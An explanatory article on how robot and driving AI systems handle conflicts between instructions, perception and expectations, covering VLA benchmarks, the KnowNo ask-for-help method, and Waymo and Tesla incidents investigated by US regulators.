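The approach score is the distance the gripper closes under the invalid instruction divided by the distance it closes under the valid one, capped at 100%. Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from a bowl. If it comes within 2 cm under the valid instruction and within 10 cm under the invalid one, it closes 38 cm and 30 cm, so its score is 30 ÷ 38, or 79%. Another measure, action suppression, is the percentage by which the arm's commanded movements shrink under the invalid instruction. An arm that stayed still would score close to 0% on approach and 100% on suppression.

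| Model | Task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, invalid instruction | Approach ratio in failures | Action suppression in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% | 37.0% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% | 17.8% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% | 13.3% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% | 20.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 19.9% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 32.0% |
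| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% | 19.2% |

OpenVLA looks the most cautious of the eight when judged by completed tasks alone, but much of this apparent caution was probably poor execution of a task it was still attempting. In its failures, the gripper still covered more than two-thirds of the usual approach to the object, and its movements were only 37% smaller.

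Hou and colleagues also report that the first 20 movements in the failed runs closely resembled the normal ones, with average similarity scores of 65% to 85%. This is weaker evidence, because both runs begin at the same point and the arm has had little time to diverge. On their scale, two paths that are 5 cm apart on average still score about 61%. If the arm normally moved 10 cm in those 20 steps, an arm that hadn't moved at all would also score about 61%.

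Individual failures also varied widely around these averages. For nearly every model, the approach ratio was at least 90% in a quarter of the failures, but in others the arm behaved quite differently from normal. Failed Persistence is therefore common but doesn't explain every failure. The measures describe only movement, so they can't show whether a model registered the conflict.

### Why a warning didn't reliably help the arms

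The added prompt told the VLAs to check whether the task's premises were true and to hold back if they weren't. With this prompt, none of the eight models improved on all four movement measures. Only four showed a lower approach ratio, and only four reduced their movements more.

In two models, the prompt mainly reduced performance on valid tasks. π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often after an invalid instruction, but it also completed valid tasks 38.8 points less often. The first drop would look like progress in a benchmark without valid tasks. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. Hou and colleagues conclude that the prompt disrupted these models generally and didn't make them more selective.

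A similar prompt had a large effect on the planners in RoboAbstention, and differences in training probably explain much of the contrast. The planners are language models trained extensively to follow written policies, and they can reply that there is no red mug. These VLAs learned LIBERO from demonstrations of an arm carrying out short commands. A paragraph about premises is unlike those commands, and a demonstration of a successful task never shows the arm holding still because the command was wrong. A developer could train a VLA to reject false premises, but these were the standard released versions.

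### When a familiar scene overrides the instruction

An arm that does its usual task after an impossible instruction might be guessing what the person meant. If the only bowl on the table is black and someone asks for "the white bowl", handing over the black one could be the most helpful response. Researchers need instructions that are unusual but possible to find out whether arms are making such guesses or ignoring the words.

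Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a test, LIBERO-CF, in *When Vision Overrides Language*. It keeps the familiar LIBERO scenes but gives the robot a different task, such as picking up an object that had only ever been part of the background. The table shows how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the one from the original task. It could touch both in the same run.

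| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the original object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The arms were repeating what they had learned to do in that scene. They can't have been interpreting the instruction charitably, because the requested object was there and the instruction was clear. Fang and colleagues also removed the instruction altogether, and OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69% of the original LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 completed 52%. In the group of tasks that share a single scene, where only the instruction shows which task to do, each of the three models completed 10% or less.

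Fang and colleagues describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

The first factor on the right is what the arm would tend to do if it saw the scene without an instruction. If every demonstration in that scene showed an arm moving the black bowl, this factor heavily favours that action, and an ordinary instruction may not outweigh it. It acts like the overconfident prior of 9,999 to 1 for four-legged dogs, except that it comes from demonstrations and is triggered by the picture. Removing the original object from the scene weakened this tendency. Across the three models, the arm touched the requested object in 64% of runs, up from 39%.

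The same thing happened on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical white cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. In ten attempts at each, the arm touched the left cup twice and the right cup three times.

The white bowl instruction comes from ICBench, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*. ICBench covers 30 LIBERO tasks and three VLAs, and changes a colour or spatial relation in the instruction so that it no longer fits the scene. On the spatial layout tasks, π0.5 completed the original task 97.4% of the time with the normal instruction and 96.2% of the time when the instruction gave the wrong colour for the object. The completion rate was at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of model, task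 group and type of contradiction.

ICBench counts all of these completions as faults, which is too strict if the person wanted the black bowl. But the LIBERO-CF results make it unlikely that the arms were working out what the person meant, and a person who wanted a white bowl would get a black one with no sign that anything was wrong.

Both papers propose fixes that strengthen the influence of the instruction. Fang and colleagues compute the arm's next movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

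movement = movement without instruction + ω × (movement with instruction − movement without instruction)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary model. With ω = 1.5 and a separately trained model to supply the movement the arm would make without instructions, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46% of runs instead of 31%. A larger ω makes the arm follow the instruction more closely but handle objects less accurately.

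Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead shift the model's attention towards the words that carry the instruction's meaning. In one group of tasks, this cut π0's completion rate after an impossible spatial instruction from 76% to 36%, while π0.5's rate hardly changed. On a real arm, the adjusted π0 responded to contradictory instructions by hovering or closing its gripper on nothing, which the paper counts as safe behaviour. Hovering may be safe, but an arm that reaches out and grasps at empty air could equally be showing Failed Persistence, and a completion rate of 36% can't be used to tell which it is.

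Giving the words of the instruction more influence might stop the arm from grabbing the blue mug out of habit, but the arm would still have no way to report that the red one is missing.

### An arm that attends to the object and reaches elsewhere

Vision doesn't override language in every VLA. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran two tests on six models to distinguish two behaviors. One test kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, and the other swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task, whatever the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the instruction, but went to where the named object had stood in training, even if it was now somewhere else.

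*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) similarly reports that altered instructions made the arm carry out other tasks from its training. The words affected which familiar behaviour the arm selected, but didn't make it do what was asked. The arm could also choose the wrong object and still follow it after it had moved, so it was using both the camera and the instruction, but neither in the way the person needed.

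In LIBERO-CF, by contrast, π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original object. A likely reason is that an instruction can direct the arm to a location learned in training only if the model was trained to fetch that object, and many of the LIBERO-CF requests were for objects it had never had to fetch in that scene.

π0.5 also provides the clearest robotic case of a model that registers what it sees and acts on something else. When Zhang, Li and colleagues moved an object, the attention from its name in the instruction shifted to its new position in the image, to 6.4 times the average for the image. The arm still usually went to the old place. Attention alone doesn't prove that the model used this information, so they blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect movement. On one route, the image tokens first take in the name of the object and the part that generates movement then draws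 on those image tokens. The other route runs straight from the instruction to the movement.

| Change to π0.5 | Reached the moved object, out of 200 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

So information about the object's new position was already guiding the arm in some runs, but the direct route was pulling the arm back to the old place. When every object was in its usual position, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because both routes send the arm to the same place until somebody moves the object.

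Zhang, Li and colleagues then amplified the first route and removed the effect of the second while the model generated each movement. On a larger set of runs with moved objects, π0.5 reached the object 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of the tasks, up from 16.6%. This is direct evidence that the model contained usable information that wasn't guiding its movements, but it applies only to π0.5. In π0, blocking either route never led the arm to the moved object, and attention from the name didn't follow the object, so π0 may not have located it.

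### KnowNo and the decision to ask

A robot that is unsure which mug to bring can ask, but it needs a rule for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which provides such a rule for robots that use a language model as planner. The planner receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The planner then scores each option by the probability it assigns to that letter as the answer.

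The scores aren't reliable on their own, because language models are often overconfident. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from past cases, to turn the scores into a decision. For example, the robot's owner might accept an error rate of 15% and use 99 past cases to set the cut-off.

1. For each of the 99 cases, a person marks the correct option.
2. The software subtracts the planner's score for the correct option from 1. The result is high when the planner gave the correct option a low score. If the planner gave it 0.9, for example, the result is 0.1.
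3. The software sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 85th, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 85. Suppose that the 85th result is 0.70.
4. In a new case, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

Now someone asks for the red mug, and the description of the scene lists a blue mug, a red bowl and a plate. These invented scores show what could happen:

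| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Bring the blue mug | 0.41 | Yes |
| B. Bring the red bowl | 0.35 | Yes |
| C. Bring the plate | 0.04 | No |
| D. Do nothing | 0.02 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.18 | No |

Two options are left, so the robot asks whether the person wants the blue mug or the red bowl. A robot that always chose the highest-scoring option would have brought the blue mug. If the blue mug had scored 0.80, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have brought it without asking.

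The 85th result works as a cut-off because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the results are put in order. It therefore has an 85% chance of landing in one of the first 85, and whenever it does, the correct option scores at least 0.30 and the software keeps it. This holds even if the planner's scores are inaccurate. A poor planner gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the cut-off, leaves more options and makes the robot ask more often.

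KnowNo asked for help more often when Ren and colleagues gave it a weaker planner. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, they set a target success rate of 85%. With Google's PaLM 2 as planner, KnowNo arrived at the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. With the weaker GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, it was also right 87% of the time but asked in 86% of cases. A simpler rule, which added up the planner's uncalibrated scores, needed help in 81% of cases to do as well as KnowNo with PaLM 2. When the robot never asked, it had the right plan 62% of the time.

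If a robot had an 85% chance of getting each step right and errors at different steps were independent, it would complete a five-step task without a mistake only about 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and use the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so that the 85% rate applies to the whole task.

### What the guarantee covers

The options kept are guaranteed to include the correct one in at least 85% of new cases. If the person always chooses correctly when asked, and the arm carries out the plan, the robot will also complete at least 85% of its tasks.

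The promised rate is an average over all cases, as Lin and colleagues also point out, and it is guaranteed only if the new cases resemble the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in a tidy kitchen has no guarantee in a cluttered one. Even in the tidy kitchen, it could be right almost every time about plates and only half the time about mugs. The true rate also depends on which calibration cases happen to be used to set the cut-off. With 99 cases, it could easily be 3 or 4 points above or below 85%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cut-off, so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

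The guarantee also doesn't mean that the robot is right 85% of the time when it acts without asking. Suppose it asks in 60 of 100 cases, and the correct option is on its list in all 60. It acts alone in the other 40 and is wrong in 15 of them. It has met the 85% target, but it was wrong in more than a third of the cases where it acted alone.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the robot carries out its plan successfully. In the kitchen test, it had the right plan 87% of the time but finished the task only 76% of the time.

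### A confident misperception

KnowNo's planner can't see the kitchen and relies on a description supplied by an object detector or the experimenters. This is the method's most serious gap for a robot that has to deal with conflicts between a picture and an instruction. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the description matches the real scene.

Suppose the detector mistakes the red bowl for a red mug, and someone has asked for the red mug. The planner receives text that lists a red mug on the counter. It gives "bring the red mug" a score of 0.95, no other option comes near 0.30, and the robot brings the bowl without asking. The text contained no conflict for the planner to detect, because the error happened before the step at which KnowNo measures uncertainty.

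If the calibration cases had correct descriptions, these errors come on top of the 15%. A robot whose detector causes a failure in 10% of cases, independently of the planner, would complete about 0.9 × 85%, or 77%, of its tasks. The owner could instead calibrate with the detector's real output and have a person mark the correct option by looking at the actual counter. The detector's mistakes would then count towards the 15%, and the 85% average would hold. But the robot still wouldn't ask about the bowl, because its uncertainty would look the same as when there really was a red mug. The guarantee allows such errors as long as there aren't too many.

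A lower cut-off would catch the error, but the robot would ask too many questions. If the top option scores 0.95 and the next scores, say, 0.02, the robot would have to keep options that score 0.02, and it would then ask about nearly everything. A second view of the counter, or a separate detector that makes different mistakes, could help more because it would add evidence about the bowl.

### Successors to KnowNo

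*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) separates uncertainty about what the robot sees from uncertainty about what it should do, which a single score would combine. A robot that can't tell whether an object is a mug needs a better look. If it clearly sees two mugs, it needs to know which one the person wants.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. Developers normally add conformal prediction after training the planner, so the robot may keep more options than it needs and interrupt people constantly. CoFineLLM includes conformal prediction in the training and rewards the planner for leaving fewer options. The robots asked for help less often with the same guarantee. This makes the method more practical where questions are burdensome, but it doesn't address misperception.

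*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses another of KnowNo's assumptions, that the arm can carry out any plan. The system draws several possible movements from the robot's control model. A world model then predicts how each would end by predicting what the camera would see. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in words, such as a block in the back right hole. It then scores the descriptions against the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

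The robot again uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks the person what they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks someone to take over and show it how, and uses the demonstration to improve its control model. When the instruction was ambiguous, this system did 30% better than similar systems that didn't calibrate the VLM.

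For the red mug, "none of the above" is better than a forced choice between the blue mug and the red bowl. But the system would then ask for a demonstration, which can't teach the arm to pick up a mug that isn't there. The system distinguishes unclear instructions from tasks the arm can't do, but an instruction with a false premise fits neither category.

*CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that search unfamiliar buildings for an object. A VLM scores the possible moves, and the calibrated set of moves determines where the robot goes. Because the VLM takes in images, a blurred or ambiguous view can lower its scores and leave more moves in the set. KnowNo can't respond this way if its detector labels a doubtful shape simply as "mug". However, a VLM that is confident about the wrong object will still give one move a high score, and conformal prediction relies only on that score.

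## Waymo cars that asked a person what they were seeing

KnowNo's guarantee depends on someone answering the robot's question, and answering it correctly. Waymo's driverless taxis ask people questions on public roads, where neither is certain. In Austin in January 2026, a car asked whether a school bus had its signals on, got the wrong answer and drove past the bus. In San Francisco three weeks earlier, so many cars asked for help during a blackout that staff couldn't keep up, and stalled cars blocked the streets.

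In Austin, a person's report contradicted what was in front of the car's sensors. In San Francisco, the cars had a rule for the situation but sometimes asked a person to confirm what they were seeing. Nobody has shown that a language prior played a part in either case.

### How the cars get help

Waymo employs remote assistance agents to answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each request goes to an available agent with the right training, who answers it and moves on to the next car rather than watching a particular one. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.

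Waymo says its human agents only give advice, which the software can use or reject. In a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gave the example of a car that waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

McNamara also wrote that a car may request help in an ambiguous situation even if it could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. So a request doesn't prove that the software was unsure. There is no public figure for how often agents change what a car does. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for one, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

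### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but can't impose them. Its preliminary account of the Austin incident is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

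An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles including the Waymo passed the bus, and there was no crash.

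It isn't clear why the car asked. Shepardson wrote in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the question. The NTSB gives only a sequence of events, and doesn't make clear whether the first three vehicles passed before or after the car asked. If the software did treat other drivers' behaviour as evidence that the signals were off, it gave that behaviour too much weight. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes of school buses in a year, so a passing car is weak evidence that a bus has its signals off.

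### Why the car might have accepted the answer

The public record doesn't show what the car's own perception had concluded about the signals, or how the software weighed the agent's reply. At least three explanations fit the NTSB's account:

- The software missed the lights and stop arms, and the car had stopped for some other reason, such as caution around any large stationary vehicle.
- The software detected the signals but was unsure of them, and "No" tipped the balance.
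- The software detected the signals clearly, and the agent's answer overruled it.

The first would be a failure to see. The second could be a sensible use of the agent's answer as evidence, if agents seldom make this mistake. McNamara wrote that Waymo measures its agents' correctness, but he gave no figures. The third would mean that the car deferred to the agent, even if Waymo doesn't call it that.

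The question may have made things worse by asking about two facts at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the agent believed, and software that had already identified a school bus could more easily have spotted a wrong answer about whether the vehicle was one.

The agent's answer may also have added less evidence than it seemed to. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends remote assistance, agents work from the car's own camera feeds and sensor data. If so, the agent was giving a second reading of the same images, and anything that hid the stop arms from the cameras would have misled the agent too. Nobody has published what was on the agent's screen.

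Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The licence question mainly concerns Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of its agents, and this one was in Michigan. McNamara puts the median delay between a car and a US centre at about 150 milliseconds each way. The car had already stopped for the bus when it asked, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so an image a fraction of a second old would probably have shown them.

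### Advice about a path and advice about a fact

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office concluded that the Austin incident "casts doubt" on this. The assurance may still be true of some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in it, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But if an agent wrongly reports that a bus's signals are off, the lane ahead still looks clear. Passing the bus was dangerous because a child might have stepped out, and a check for obstacles can't detect that until it happens.

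Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects to the word "advice". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says this happened in an earlier Waymo mishap.

Changing Lanes replies that if the guidance doesn't match the situation, the car can ask again or refuse it and remain in a safe state. That would have worked well on East Oltorf Street, because the car was already stationary and waiting until the bus withdrew its stop arms would have caused little trouble. But the software can detect a mismatch only if it makes its own assessment of the signals and keeps that assessment after the human agent replies.

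In December 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo about earlier school bus incidents in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It wanted to know what role remote assistance played, what criteria let a car pass a stopped bus, and which elements of perception and planning influenced each decision. The same details about 12 January would show which of the three explanations is right. When Markey asked for descriptions of incidents involving remote assistance, McNamara declined, saying that incident-level logs are confidential.

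### The recall before the incident

Waymo had recalled the software in 3,067 cars a month earlier because cars were driving past stopped school buses, but it gave a different cause. According to Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that Waymo broadly deployed in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

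This is a clearer conflict between perception and expectation than the one in January. The cars were already yielding to the bus when a prediction about another vehicle's intentions led them to move. But the prediction came from driving software, and Waymo's explanation doesn't involve language.

The first known case was on 22 September, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Between 5 and 17 November it updated every affected car so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. The car in the January incident should therefore have had the fix. But the fix helps only if the software treats the signals as active, and the agent had just told it they weren't.

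The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency added another from 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of those later incidents, which may or may not involve remote assistance.

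Waymo responds that it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if it is caught. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports come from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on witnesses.

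Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do. To settle this, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met, a number NHTSA also asked for.

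The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the 12 January incident. When the investigation began that month, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's rule was that its cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

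Even with the rule, the software sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was making the safest choice. The blackout caused a sudden rise in these requests. A backlog built up, and the late replies made the existing traffic jams worse.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing in March 2026. That is roughly one stalled car for every five of the 7,000 successful signal crossings, so the crossings alone leave out a large part of what happened. The ratio isn't a failure rate, because some cars stalled away from signals and others may have been stuck behind traffic.

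People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

### Why asking failed

Asking a person for confirmation makes sense at a single dark signal. The light may have failed, or the camera may have missed a light that is on, and a person can help tell which. But each car also asked separately during a blackout, when thousands of these questions had the same cause and nearly all had the same answer.

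An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can overwhelm a staff of 70. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and that an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. On average, only 25 agents are busy. Then the lights go out, and 1,000 of the cars need an answer after every five minutes of driving. Even if all 70 agents work only for those cars, they can answer 140 questions a minute, enough to keep 700 cars moving. At any moment, the other 300 are stopped, and each waits more than two minutes for a reply.

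The real situation could easily have been worse, because a waiting car can trap others that need no help. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, noticed some Waymo cars blocking others in pictures of the jams. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, his article, suggests that the company might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

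Smith also speculated about why the cars had stopped. The blackout might have cut their wireless connections, the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended, or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later described a backlog, which fits a poor system best, although a shortage of agents would also cause a backlog. If the cars did reject the agents' recommendations, the mistake would have been the opposite of the one in Austin, because the software would have rejected people's answers too readily.

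### What a car should do while it waits

Smith mainly criticized where the cars stopped. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning that within its service area the car can do all the driving and stop safely without a person's help. Smith says that if a car waits for assistance by pausing in a live traffic lane, in a way that a human driver wouldn't, it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over.

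Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection, according to McNamara. But a car in a long queue may still have a good connection, so it might not pull over. Pulling over is also harder on a gridlocked city street than on a freeway with a shoulder, and Aurora's answer describes how its trucks are designed to behave without showing how they perform in a blackout.

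At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and blamed the surge in requests, which had also slowed its hotline for first responders. City officials complained that emergency staff had waited almost an hour for a response in one case, and that moving the company's cars wasn't their job. Waymo accepted that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many agents it had for the size of its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity. Two weeks earlier it had published figures of about 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but those were for February, not the night of the blackout.

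Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. By the time of the hearing, it had also adjusted the driving software, given hotline staff more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

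The information about power cuts is a sensible remedy because it comes from outside the car. If the power is out across a district, a signal that looks dark probably is dark, and the car has less reason to ask a person. But if the power has come back at one intersection and the car's camera fails to detect the light, the information could mislead the car. It would then treat a red light as a four-way stop and might pull out in front of traffic that has a green light.

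The car in the Austin incident needed either a better answer or a reason to distrust the one it got, so fewer requests would not have prevented the incident. A second agent could check every reply that would let a car pass a stopped school bus. This would add to the workload, but only for a narrow set of questions where a mistake could kill a child. The right fallback also differs between the two cases. A car with any doubt about the answer should have stayed where it was in Austin, but staying put blocked the ambulance in San Francisco.

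## Tesla and Uber crashes in which the software missed or misread the road

US regulators are investigating nine crashes in which Tesla's software kept driving through glare, fog or dust, apparently without detecting in time that its cameras' view was impaired. In an older crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car detected a woman more than five seconds before hitting her but kept predicting her path incorrectly.

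These crashes are useful as analogies because the software relied on an assumption about the road when it needed better evidence from its sensors, or already had it. Nobody has shown that a language prior caused any of them.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It detects the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and alert the driver.

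NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA also learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

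NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars is a small number, and it doesn't show whether FSD is worse than a human driver in fog. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps in how Tesla recorded and labelled its data.

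In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) later extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a decision to close the case.

### When software can't tell that its view is blocked

A system can ask for help, slow down or hand over control only if something triggers it to. For FSD in fog, the trigger is the degradation detection system. If that system doesn't respond, the software treats the image as normal and never checks whether the driver should take over.

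The log-odds rule shows why this is so dangerous. When a camera detects no car ahead, that is strong evidence of an empty road in clear weather but almost none in thick fog, where it would probably detect nothing either way. Suppose a car is in the way 2% of the time, so the odds are 49 to 1 that the road is empty. Suppose also that the software never reports a car that isn't there, and misses 1% of real cars in clear weather and 90% in glare. Detecting no car then raises the odds of an empty road to 4,900 to 1 in clear weather, but only to about 54 to 1 in glare.

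Detecting nothing in clear weather multiplies the odds of an empty road by 100, which leaves a 0.02% chance of a car. In glare, it multiplies them by only 1.1, which leaves a 1.8% chance. Software that hasn't detected the glare will therefore underestimate the chance of a car by a factor of about 90. Its confidence will also be high, so a rule that hands over control when confidence is low won't be triggered, just as KnowNo didn't request help with the mislabelled bowl.

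Losing track of a car the software had already detected is a different fault. A vehicle that was 40 metres ahead a second ago is almost certainly still nearby, even if glare has hidden it. Expecting it to still be there would have been more reliable than trusting the latest image. NHTSA hasn't published how FSD handles a vehicle that disappears from view, so we can't tell whether the software stopped tracking the vehicle too soon or failed in some other way.

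A correct warning can also come too late for the driver to act on it. At 60 mph, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up and react will travel about 67 metres before braking, and about another 51 metres under hard braking. To leave room to stop, the warning has to come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed.

### Tesla's changes to the warning

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

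Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Even if it works as described against glare, it is less clear how it would help when fog or dust blocks the light before it reaches the camera.

Tesla may also have weakened the warnings in 2024, when it turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what studies it did on whether drivers would still respond. NHTSA also lists public statements that may have led drivers to expect too much. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video stating that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

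Making a warning less sensitive or less intrusive can be justified. If alerts are usually false, drivers learn to ignore them, and a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it. NHTSA also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards.

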